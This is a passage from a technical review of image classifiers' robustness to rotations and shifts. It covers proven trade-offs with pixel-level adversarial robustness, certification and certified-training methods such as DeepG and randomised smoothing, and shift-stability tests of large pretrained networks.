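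If the adversary can rotate the shape by 180 degrees, both orientations belong to one family with two different labels. An invariant classifier must give both the same label, so its natural accuracy is at most 90%. The second classifier labels every unaltered image correctly, but the adversary can always turn a 6 into what looks like a 9, or the reverse. With a limit of 30 degrees, the adversary can't rotate one orientation into anything near the other, so the two form separate families with one label each, and robustness no longer conflicts with natural accuracy.

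The proofs depend on the families being separate. If all rotations are allowed, every image belongs to exactly one family, which contains all its rotated versions. Limited rotations don't produce separate families. With a limit of 30 degrees, an image at 0 degrees is within range of one at 25, which is within range of one at 50, and so on. If the shape occurred at every angle, a classifier whose answer never changed within 30 degrees of any image would have to give the same answer at every angle, including for both 6 and 9. Yang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the data fall into separate groups of angles with gaps between them.

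Lp balls generally overlap in the same way. For example, plain grey pictures could be labelled "dark" if their brightness is below 0.5 and "light" if it is above. Two pictures with brightness 0.49 and 0.51 would then be within each other's L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, so a classifier that labels both correctly is not robust on either. Yang and colleagues use such overlap to explain why their result does not contradict published examples in which L-infinity robustness must reduce accuracy.

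Lp balls also cause no conflict if images with different labels are always more than twice the perturbation budget apart. But a chain of small pixel changes can turn any picture into any other, whereas no chain of rotations can turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog.

### How far real training meets the assumptions

In practice nobody knows where in its family an image lies. If photographs in the data are tilted by up to 15 degrees either way, the adversary needs a range of 30 degrees either way to get from any tilt to any other. A photograph already tilted by 15 degrees can then end up at 45, outside its family. The loss that training minimises is therefore an upper bound on $L_{\text{rob}}$, as Yang and colleagues point out, and the theorems don't directly apply to it.

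Their proofs also assume that each grid of pixels comes from exactly one continuous picture, which they regard as a technical condition that typically holds. Interpolation can violate it, because a sharp black-and-white edge halfway across a column of pixels gives the same grey values as a real grey stripe. Cropping can be a more serious problem, because a rotation may push the one detail that separates two classes out of the frame. This is probably rare for rotations of up to 30 degrees and objects near the centre.

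Finite data and imperfect optimisation are likely to matter more. The theorems compare exact minimisers with unlimited data and give no estimate of how close a trained network comes. One of Yang's comparisons is a useful check. Besides training on worst-of-10 images alone, they trained on the original images together with the worst-of-10 ones:

| | | Standard | Worst-of-10 | Originals and worst-of-10 |
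|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Natural accuracy | 95.48% | 96.03% | 96.56% |
| | Grid accuracy | 18.85% | 90.35% | 88.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Natural accuracy | 92.11% | 91.76% | 93.44% |
| | Grid accuracy | 9.52% | 71.17% | 68.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | Natural accuracy | 70.23% | 68.79% | 73.03% |
| | Grid accuracy | 5.09% | 38.21% | 35.93% |

With the originals included, natural accuracy is one to three points higher than after standard training on all three datasets, and most of the gain in grid accuracy remains. Spatial robustness therefore doesn't require the small losses seen with worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The theorems predict only that natural accuracy won't fall. The increase probably comes from the extra variety, which helps when data are limited.

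### A constructed conflict with pixel robustness

A spatially robust classifier could keep its natural accuracy and still become easier to fool with pixel changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, construct a distribution in which this is almost unavoidable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and an "image" consists of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

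$$x_0\sim\mathcal N\big(y,\,1/\alpha^2\big),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N\big(y\,\alpha/\sqrt d,\;1\big).$$

Each weak feature is almost pure noise, but when $\alpha=2$, the sign of their sum matches the label about 98% of the time.

The two adversaries attack different features. A pixel adversary with an L-infinity budget of $2\alpha/\sqrt d$ can reverse the average of every weak feature, so that they point to the wrong label, but for large $d$ it barely changes $x_0$. A spatial adversary gains nothing by moving weak features among themselves, because they all have the same distribution. It can only move $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N=7\times7=49$.

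A classifier that uses only $x_0$ resists the pixel adversary, and one that ignores all $N$ positions and sums the remaining weak features resists the spatial adversary. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can resist both well, because every classifier's average error under the two attacks is at least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$.

In the proof, the two attacks produce nearly identical images from opposite labels. The pixel adversary takes an image with label $+1$ and reverses the weak features, which leaves a strong feature near $+1$ among weak features typical of $-1$. The spatial adversary starts with an image labeled $-1$, whose weak features are already typical of $-1$. It moves the true strong feature in among the others and puts a value near $+1$ in its place. Roughly ten of the 49 noisy values available are close enough to $+1$ to use. The classifier has to give both images the same label,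 so it misclassifies one of them.

For $\alpha=2$, $N=49$ and at least 200 weak features, separate classifiers can each have an error below 10% against the one attack they are designed for, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on real images, using the usual rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The L-infinity budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. These are average accuracies under the two attacks:

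| | Two specialised classifiers | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed distribution | above 90% | at most about 57.5% |
| MNIST | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 77% | 73.0% |

The trained networks lose four or five points of accuracy, a much smaller conflict than the near-total one in the constructed distribution, and some of that loss may be avoidable. On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they could fit both goals and fell short only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh also note that black corners identify most rotated images. A system could send images with black corners to the spatial specialist and all others to the pixel specialist, matching the specialists' average. Joint training did not find this solution, which suggests a weakness in the training.

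A mixed attack uses a fraction $\beta$ of the rotation and shift limits and a fraction $1-\beta$ of the pixel budget. For linear classifiers, mixing two Lp attacks in this way is no stronger than letting the adversary choose one of them. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing pixel changes with spatial ones can be stronger, again for linear classifiers on the constructed data. Their networks were also less accurate when the adversary could mix the two attacks instead of choosing one, with accuracy falling from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

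### Random rotations and pixel budgets

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Can we have it all?*, study random spatial transformations instead of worst-case ones. Their constructed data again have one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The weak features follow a fixed pattern of signs $c_t=\pm1$:

$$x_t\sim\mathcal N\big(2c_t\,y/\sqrt d,\;1\big),\qquad t=1,\dots,d.$$

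A spatial transformation shifts the pattern cyclically by a random multiple of $m$ places and leaves $x_0$ in place. With $m=d/4$, this imitates quarter-turns around a central pixel. The pixel budget is $4/\sqrt d$, just enough to reverse the whole pattern.

Let $a$ be the accuracy under pixel attack and $s$ the random accuracy. The theorem amounts to

$$a\;\le\;1-\frac{1-p}{p}\,s .$$

If $p=0.6$, a classifier with a random accuracy of 90% can keep at most 40% accuracy under pixel attack. The proof resembles the previous one. An attacked image with label $+1$ usually has $x_0=+1$ and the pattern for $-1$, as does an ordinary image with label $-1$ whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier that gets the ordinary image right must misclassify the attacked one. The pixel adversary can also imitate a shifted pattern, so the bound on ordinary accuracy also applies to random accuracy.

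The theorem is weaker evidence of a conflict between pixel robustness and spatial invariance than it first appears. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ has 60% accuracy in all three settings: natural, random and under pixel attack. It is also perfectly invariant, since the spatial transformations never move $x_0$. Pixel robustness in this model therefore reduces accuracy, as an earlier result on the same kind of data had shown, but not invariance.

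An appendix gives a refined bound for different values of $m$. Kamath and colleagues conclude from it that, for $m=d/2$, if $p$ approaches 1/2 and the error under attack approaches zero, high pixel robustness makes random accuracy as bad as guessing. Those two limits can't occur together. The adversary may leave an image unchanged, so $a\le s$ also holds for the unshifted data, and combining this with the bound gives $a\le p$. When $p$ is near 1/2, the error under attack is therefore at least about 1/2, so the refined bound allows a random accuracy of 75%.

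Their experiments cover MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained ordinary and quarter-turn equivariant networks on random rotations, widening the range in steps up to ±180 degrees. As the range grew, the networks' predictions changed less under rotation but more under PGD. They also trained networks with PGD at increasing budgets. As the budget grew, predictions changed more often under random rotations and shifts.

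The accuracies of a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 give a less clear picture. Rotations go up to 180 degrees, and the pixel budget is 8/255:

| Training | Under pixel attack | Natural | Under random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05% | 92.89% | 33.99% |
| Random rotations | 0.00% | 85.00% | 83.78% |
| PGD | 44.88% | 80.08% | 33.07% |
| PGD, then random rotations | 0.00% | 85.46% | 83.99% |
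| PGD on randomly rotated images | 32.79% | 54.60% | 53.69% |
| Curriculum | 36.01% | 64.96% | 61.41% |
| Random rotations, then curriculum | 37.16% | 66.58% | 63.04% |

PGD training lowers accuracy under random rotations by less than one point, although it lowers natural accuracy by 13 points. The standard network has no robustness to pixel perturbations at this budget, so rotation training visibly reduces this robustness only at much smaller budgets, around 2/255.

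Adding rotations to PGD training does clearer harm. Accuracy under pixel attack falls from 44.88% to 32.79%, and natural accuracy falls even more. Of the images it classifies correctly before the attack, the network trained without rotations still gets 56% right under attack, and the network trained with them gets 60%. The combined task seems hard for this network to learn. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture hardly ever changes its correct label, so by Yang's second theorem the drop in natural accuracy comes from limited data and training, and invariance to rotation does not require it.

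The curriculum results support this reading. Kamath and colleagues start with rotations of up to 120 degrees and a pixel budget of 2/255, and raise both when the learning rate drops, ending at 180 degrees and 8/255. This curriculum beats direct joint training on all three accuracies, so direct training had not reached the best available trade-off. Raising only the pixel budget in steps, with rotations at 180 degrees throughout, already brings natural accuracy to 62.17%. The fourth row shows that training on one goal after the other fails, because the network forgets the first. Sun and colleagues' Pareto training similarly added pixel robustness with little loss under whole-picture transformations.

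### Shift invariance and the distance to the boundary

An invariant classifier might also be fragile because its decision boundary lies closer to the images. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) prove this for linear classifiers and cyclic shifts. Suppose a linear classifier must give every shifted copy of an image the same label. Averaged over all shifts, its score depends only on the sum of the pixel values. The largest possible margin (the width of the gap between the two classes) is therefore the gap between their pixel sums divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels.

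One example has two images, a white dot (+1) and a black dot (−1) in the same place on a grey background (0). The margin between them is 2, but it falls to $2/\sqrt d$ when all shifts of both images are included, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For a 28 by 28 image, that is about 0.07, so changing every pixel by a tiny amount is enough to change the label.

Most of this loss comes from linearity. Any white-dot image is at least $\sqrt2$ away from any black-dot image, wherever the dots are. A nonlinear rule that compares the brightest pixel with the darkest is invariant to shifts and withstands changes of up to $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$ in the L2 norm. That limit was 1 when the dots stayed in place, so invariance itself reduces it by less than a third.

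Training may not find the better rule. Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network that averages its features over all positions learns the fragile linear boundary on these two images. An infinitely wide fully connected network, which has no built-in shift invariance, keeps the margin of 2. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly in their experiment.

The most controlled test on real data uses MNIST and a network with a single convolutional layer, whose filters are as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. As cyclic padding grows to 28 pixels, the share of predictions that stay the same under a random shift rises from 18% to 98%, and the more invariant networks are less robust to PGD attacks.

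Comparisons between well-known architectures also suggest that shift invariance reduces robustness to pixel attacks, but they are harder to interpret. On ImageNet, AlexNet and vision transformers are less consistent under shifts than ResNets and more robust to pixel attacks, but they differ from ResNets in many other ways. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the results don't show how much robustness a network trained to resist pixel changes would lose if it were made shift invariant.

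Singla and colleagues also found a case where shift invariance improves pixel robustness. They made two artificial datasets of 2,000-dimensional signals and measured the average L2 change needed to fool each network. With 50 random, mutually perpendicular signals per class, the change was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. With sine and cosine waves, the figures were 0.129 and 0.272. Shifting a random signal produces many new directions that the classifier has to separate, but shifting a wave produces only a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, both of which are already in the data. Shift invariance can therefore reduce or increase pixel robustness, depending on the images.

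## Certificates and certified training for geometric transformations

A certificate guarantees that a trained network will not mislabel a particular image at any angle or shift in a stated range, either by proof or with a stated probability. Theorems about the best possible classifier don't provide this guarantee for a particular network, and a grid search can miss errors at angles between grid points. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with such a guarantee. The true worst-case accuracy is at most the grid accuracy and at least the certified accuracy from a proof.

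### From a range of shifts to a range of scores

The deterministic method starts with single pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.8, and the picture may shift by any amount $s$ from 0 to 0.5 pixels, which mixes some of the second pixel into the first. Bilinear interpolation gives the first pixel the value

$$0.2(1-s)+0.8s=0.2+0.6s,$$

which ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. Similar limits for all the other pixels define a box that contains every shifted version of the picture, along with many pictures that no shift could produce.

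Interval bound propagation carries these limits through the network. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$, inputs between $l$ and $u$ give outputs within

$$W\,\frac{l+u}{2}+b\;\pm\;|W|\,\frac{u-l}{2}.$$

A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero, so the verifier applies ReLU to both limits. At the end, every class has a range of possible scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no image shift within the range being checked can change the label.

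If the score ranges overlap, the network may fail on some transformed image, or the bounds may be too loose. Suppose a unit subtracts one pixel from another, and both have the value $0.2+0.6s$ for a shift $s$ between 0 and 0.5 because the same edge crosses both rows. The difference is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −0.3 to 0.3 because they treat the pixels as if they could shift by different amounts. Splitting the shifts into 0 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5 halves this error. The image is certified once every piece passes the test. Each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces, so a rotation with two shifts would need a million pieces at 100 per parameter.

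### Linear bounds for rotations

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) tracks how each pixel depends on the transformation. Its tool, DeepG, bounds each pixel from below and above by linear functions of the transformation's parameters. In the subtraction example, both functions are $0.2+0.6s$, and the difference is exactly zero.

Under rotation, a pixel's value follows a curve. Balunović and colleagues work through one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles $\varphi$ between 0 and 0.785 radians (45 degrees):

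1. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Linear programming finds the line that stays below all five points and is as close to them as possible on average, $1.07-0.90\varphi$.
2. The curve may dip below this line between the samples. The interpolation formula limits how fast the pixel can change, and a search that uses this limit finds that the line is at most 0.08 too high, with a tolerance of 0.02.
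3. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives $0.97-0.90\varphi$, which is a valid bound at every angle in the range.

The tests used small networks trained with random transformations and PGD on pixels. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, while plain intervals certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77.0% and plain intervals certified none.

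DeepG was slow. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) prove that the best line always touches at least one sampled point, so they can compute the candidates by formula on a graphics processor. They also replace the iterative search in the second step with a fixed, fine subdivision. For 30-degree rotations on MNIST, split into one-degree pieces, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4, although DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

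Both tools certified 86 of 100 images with 6-degree pieces and 98 with one-degree pieces. Those 98 are all the images that the network classifies correctly when upright, so the other 12 were missed with 6-degree pieces because the bounds were too loose, not because the network failed. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds each pixel by several line segments. This certified 91 images with 6-degree pieces but took 28.3 seconds per image, so smaller pieces with simpler bounds work better here.

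### Intervals for flow fields

For flow fields, *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) presents the first certificates. The method finds the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take when its displacement stays within a limit. Every pixel has its own displacement, so on a greyscale image these intervals lose nothing: any combination of values inside the box is a possible warp. (On a colour image they lose a little, because the three channels move together.)

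A smoothness requirement changes this, since neighbouring pixels must then move by similar amounts. The box contains jagged warps that violate this requirement, and the paper adds constraints to exclude some of them. Such a certificate can replace the upper bounds from stAdv and ADef, at least for small displacements and networks that a verifier can handle.

### Bounding how far a vote can move

Bounds usually loosen from layer to layer, which makes large networks hard to certify. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) add Gaussian noise to the transformation's parameters, classify many copies of the image and return the most frequent label. Engstrom's test-time voting works similarly but has no guarantee.

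Suppose the random angles have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes. If an adversary first rotates the image by $\alpha$, the votes come from angles centred on $\alpha$ instead of zero. The old and new distributions overlap, so the label's share cannot fall below

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-|\alpha|/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=10°$ and $p=0.9$, a 10-degree rotation leaves the label at least 61% of the votes, and the label keeps its majority up to 12.8 degrees. The exact $p$ is unknown, but 9,100 votes out of 10,000 show with 99.9% confidence that it is above 0.9. The guarantee holds with that confidence, and only for the classifier that votes.

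This argument assumes that rotating by $\alpha$ and then by $\beta$ is the same as rotating by $\alpha+\beta$. That doesn't hold on a pixel grid, because the second rotation resamples the image again. The resulting small change in pixel values could alter the predicted label, so the certificate has to cover it too.

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020) handles rotation and scaling by sampling closely spaced transformations across the range. It bounds how much the pixel values can differ between any transformed image and the nearest sampled one, then uses smoothing with pixel noise to certify all pixel changes up to that size. This takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues, who developed GeoRobust, report that TSS needs 17.7 seconds for an MNIST image and about 20 minutes for an ImageNet image.

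Interpolation also causes a problem in deployment, where a system may receive an image that someone has already rotated. Rotating it back does not restore the original, so a proof that covers all rotations of the received image may not cover the original. Fischer, Baader and Vechev distinguish a robustness score computed in advance on a test set, which holds on average for similar images, from a certificate computed for each incoming image.

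### Training on the bound

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss that its search finds, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound on the loss. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, made this practical with a fast interval verifier. For each training image, their method goes through these steps:

1. Draw a parameter $\theta$ at random from the whole range, such as an angle between −10 and 10 degrees.
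2. Compute an interval for every pixel over the small range from $\theta-\nu$ to $\theta+\nu$.
3. Pass the intervals through the network and form the worst-case scores $\hat f$, which combine the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limits for all the others.
4. Update the weights on a mixture of the ordinary loss at $\theta$ and the loss of the worst-case scores:

$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(x_\theta),y\big)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(x,\theta\pm\nu),y\big).$$

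Suppose the network scores the correct class 2.5 and the only other class 1.5 at $\theta$, for a loss of 0.31. If the limits are 2 to 3 for the correct class and 0.5 to 2.5 for the other, the worst-case scores are 2 and 2.5, which give a loss of 0.97. The second term therefore keeps pushing the two ranges apart even though the network already classifies the image correctly. To help training converge, $\kappa$ falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 while $\nu$ grows from zero.

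The method is closer to random augmentation than to worst-of-$k$, because it does not look for the worst angle in the whole range. It adds a guarantee for a tiny neighbourhood of each random draw. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, this neighbourhood is 0.001 degrees wide, and certification splits the range into 100,000 pieces. One pass through the training data took 6.1 seconds, compared with 5.1 for augmentation.

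Yang, Laurel and colleagues compared training methods on this task, using their interval verifier for all of them:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Augmentation and PGD on pixels | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Augmentation and interval bounds on pixel changes | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| Certified geometric training | 80.5% | 63.2% |

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, so the 0.04% does not mean that augmentation leaves the network with almost no robustness. For 2-pixel shifts on MNIST, the verifier that gave this figure certified none of the images for a network trained with augmentation and PGD, while DeepG certified 77% for a network trained in the same way.

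A larger $\nu$ usually raises certified accuracy but lowers natural accuracy. For small rotations and shears on CIFAR-10, increasing $\nu$ raised certified accuracy from 45.6% to 51.7% and lowered natural accuracy from 73.5% to 69.8%. Increasing it further lowered both.

The method also worked on a network that predicts a steering angle from a road picture. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, the verifier's upper bound on the worst-case error averaged 97.56 degrees after ordinary training with augmentation and 8.05 degrees after certified training. The average error on unrotated pictures also fell, from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees, though dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, lowered it further, to 4.85.

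### Certified accuracy next to search results

The table gives shares of all tested images. "Pixel PGD" means PGD on pixels combined with augmentation. The random search used 100 transformations per image. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class set of small photographs.

| Dataset and range | Training or defence | Verifier | Natural | After search | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30° | Pixel PGD | Cohen and colleagues | 98% | 98% (random) | 98% |
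| MNIST, 2 pixels | Pixel PGD | DeepG | 100% | 99% (random) | 77% |
| MNIST, 50° | TSS | TSS | not reported | 98.2% (grid) | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | Pixel PGD | Cohen and colleagues | 74% | 66% (random) | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | TSS | TSS | not reported | 74.8% (grid) | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 30° | TSS | TSS | not reported | 66.4% (grid) | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | Certified training | Intervals | 80.5% | not reported | 63.2% |
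| Tiny ImageNet, 5° | Certified training | Intervals | 26.0% | not reported | 13.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5° | No geometric training | Cohen and colleagues | 59% | not reported | 18% |

The certificates come close to the search results for single rotations on small images. On CIFAR-10 with the pixel-PGD network, only one image in 100 was still classified correctly throughout the random search but received no certificate. For TSS, the gap is three to four points on CIFAR-10, but Wang and colleagues ran the grid search on the published networks, possibly without the voting that the certificate requires. None of these results covers Engstrom's combination of 30-degree rotations and 3-pixel shifts.

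Yang, Laurel and colleagues concluded in 2022 that training a network for certifiability and then using a fast, loose verifier works better than verifying an ordinary network precisely. Results from Cohen and colleagues in 2026 weaken that conclusion. On 100 Tiny ImageNet images, they certified 18% for a network without geometric training, and that network had more than twice the natural accuracy of the certified-trained one. With so few images, the 18% is uncertain by about four points, but the difference in natural accuracy is far too large to be chance. Certified training still looks useful on CIFAR-10. The certified-trained network matched the pixel-PGD network's certified rate of 65% on the 100 images from the DeepG evaluation, and its natural accuracy was nine points higher over the full test set.

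### Global optimisation for large networks

GeoRobust can handle ImageNet networks because it needs only their outputs, but its guarantee is weaker than a proof. When the search stops, it estimates the lowest possible margin by starting from the lowest margin found and subtracting the steepest slope measured times the size of the box around that point. The estimate fails if the margin drops more steeply between evaluated points, or if the true minimum lies in a different box. DeepG instead derives its limit on the slope from the interpolation formula.

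In the one-parameter tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, GeoRobust's verified accuracy equalled the grid accuracy every time. This suggests that GeoRobust searches well, but both methods check a finite number of points and could miss the same narrow failure. The estimated lower bound is much looser on large networks. For one ImageNet ResNet-50 under combined rotation, shift and scaling, accuracy after the search was 54.0% and the estimated lower bound was 31.1%, which leaves almost a quarter of the images undecided.

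Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, reduce several transformation parameters to one by running a space-filling curve through their whole range. Their tool searches along the curve while estimating how fast the margin can change. It scales to ResNet-152, vision transformers and video classifiers. They acknowledge that the search can settle on a local minimum and wrongly declare an image robust, and they give conditions under which this cannot happen. Outside those conditions they rely on heuristics, and they found no wrong results on two sets of verification benchmarks.

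The theory requires extra conditions when the network is only part of a system. In Theau and Ducoffe's runway system, the solver that computes an aircraft's position from image corners can become unstable for some arrangements of the corners. The convergence guarantee applies only where the solver is stable, and their framework does not cover translations.

### The range, the padding and the interpolation rule

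A certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees does not cover a rotation of 31 degrees. Separate certificates for rotations and for shifts do not cover a picture that is both rotated and shifted. A certificate also holds only for the interpolation rule and padding used in its proof. For example, the proof might use black padding in the corners, where a tilted camera would record new scenery.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, measured the effect of padding when certifying robustness to camera movements in front of flat objects such as road signs. These movements change the image by a homography, which keeps straight lines straight but allows perspective. For sideways camera turns of up to 2.5 degrees, they certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images with black padding and 42% with reflected content.

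On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% for rotations of up to 1 degree to 25% for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, Durand and colleagues certified 16% of test images under camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% under rotations of 1 degree.

They interpret the runway result as limited robustness, but loose bounds may account for part of it. Their verifier is exact for the bounded set of images, but that set includes images that no camera movement could produce. They say the usual remedy is to split the range into smaller pieces, which raised the certified share on MNIST from 86% to 98% for Cohen and colleagues. Searching for actual errors within 1 degree would show how many of the other 99% of runway images the network gets wrong.

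## Tests on large pretrained models and real changes of viewpoint

In the certificates and most of the training experiments, software rotates or shifts a finished picture. When a real camera turns slightly, however, one strip of the scene leaves the frame and another enters, and when it moves around an object, it records surfaces that the first picture did not contain. Researchers have tested larger networks under both kinds of change, sometimes with random transformations and sometimes with a search for harmful ones.

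### One-pixel shifts without a search

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often ImageNet networks' predictions change when an image moves by one pixel. In each test, they applied one fixed kind of shift to 1,000 images rather than searching for a harmful shift. In the crop test, they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, then moved the square by one pixel diagonally. In the embedding test, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.

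Three PyTorch networks changed their top label for 6% to 7% of the images in the crop test and for 18% to 20% in the embedding test. A ResNet-50 from another software library did so for 29% of the images in the embedding test.

One cause is subsampling: most networks skip positions to save computation. Without subsampling, averaging the output of convolutional layers over all positions should remove the effect of a shift, because these layers are equivariant to shifts. InceptionResNetV2 has a total subsampling factor of 60 along each axis, so exact invariance holds for only about one shift in 3,600.

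Blurring before subsampling is the standard remedy in signal processing, but a network's nonlinear units can undo its effect. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a row of seven pixels, all 0 except for a 1 in the middle. Blurring the row with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and reading every second position gives 0, 4, 4, 0. If the 1 starts one pixel further left, the result is 1, 6, 1, 0. Both results add up to 8, but if a unit first passes on only values above 5, the sums become 0 and 6. In line with this, networks with added blur still changed their label about 15% of the time in the embedding test.

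Training with random crops teaches a network to ignore one-pixel shifts mainly in pictures that resemble the training images. Azulay and Weiss sorted the test images by their similarity to the ten nearest training images and repeated the crop test. The network's label almost never changed for the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. On CIFAR-10, augmentation mainly helped on pictures prepared like the training pictures, much as Engstrom's networks depended on the kind of corners in their training images.

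### Realistic shifts of newer networks

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested networks trained on far more data and added a search. They cut 224-pixel windows from 256-pixel images, so moving the window by one pixel removes a column on one side and adds a column of real image content on the other. In all 1,000 test photographs, the object is visible in every possible window. DINOv2 was trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images and OpenCLIP on two billion captioned images, while the ResNet and the two ConvNeXt networks were trained on ImageNet alone. AFC is invariant to cyclic shifts by design.

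The table gives the share of images whose label stays the same, first under a random shift and then under the most harmful one:

| Network | Accuracy | Random, 1 pixel | Searched, 1 pixel | Random, up to 9 pixels | Searched, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74% | 94.50% | 86.45% | 91.60% | 69.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29% | 96.10% | 89.79% | 92.79% | 75.18% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 97.92% | 94.35% | 96.33% | 85.65% |
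| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 94.44% | 85.37% | 90.54% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 97.60% | 93.45% | 95.87% | 84.16% |
| AFC | 74.91% | 99.05% | 97.28% | 96.57% | 87.67% |

Every network looks fairly stable under random shifts of up to nine pixels, but searching for the worst shift changes OpenCLIP's label for more than a third of the images and DINOv2's for about a sixth. Some of these labels were already wrong before the shift, so not every change is a new error. DINOv2's accuracy under the worst shift is at least 68% (84.11% minus the 15.84% of images whose label changes).

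Pretraining on more data did not reliably make networks more stable. OpenCLIP is slightly less stable than ResNet-50, and DINOv2 is about as stable as ConvNeXt-L. Size may help, since ConvNeXt-L is clearly more stable than the smaller ConvNeXt-T. But ConvNeXt-L is also more accurate, and Shifman and Weiss point out that accuracy contributes to stable labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenCLIP, which they tested with a nearest-neighbour rule instead of a trained linear classifier.

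Their headline figure, that a one-pixel shift can significantly affect about 40% of images, refers to changes in an image's closest match, not its label. They used each network's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, then searched for a shift that changed the top match. With DINOv2, this succeeded for 37.58% of the images. Two almost identical golf balls can swap ranks after a tiny change in the features, so this test is much stricter than one based on labels.

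### Choosing a window and averaging over positions

Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that requires no training. A fixed filter scores every 140-pixel window in a 224-pixel picture, and the network classifies only the window with the highest score. If the picture shifts by one pixel, the same window usually still has the highest score, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. The selected window can change only if the old one leaves the frame or a higher-scoring one enters.

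Suppose the winning window is equally likely to be anywhere in a picture $n$ pixels wide, and let $k$ be the window's width. The probability that no shift of up to $\Delta$ pixels changes the window is then at least

$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

For $n=224$ and $k=140$, this gives 91% for one pixel and 42% for nine. The labels are more stable than that, because the network often gives two different windows the same label. With a random filter, the share of DINOv2's labels that the search failed to change rose from 93.45% to 98.68% for one pixel and from 84.16% to 89.88% for up to nine. Accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.66%. The method covers only whole-pixel shifts, and its argument doesn't apply to rotations, because a rotated picture no longer contains the original windows.

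Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, changed the network instead. They took VGG-16, an older network whose last layers depend on where a feature appears in the picture, and added global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. The "Final" version applies it once, at the end, and "Multi" applies it after every pooling stage.

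They tested these networks on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction, and averaged the results over a grid of shifts without searching for the worst shift of each image. Compared with centred images, accuracy fell by an average of 9 points for the original design, 6 for Final and 5 for Multi. In a separate MNIST experiment, accuracy rose and fell as the shift grew, recovering whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size. This is the subsampling problem that Azulay and Weiss had described.

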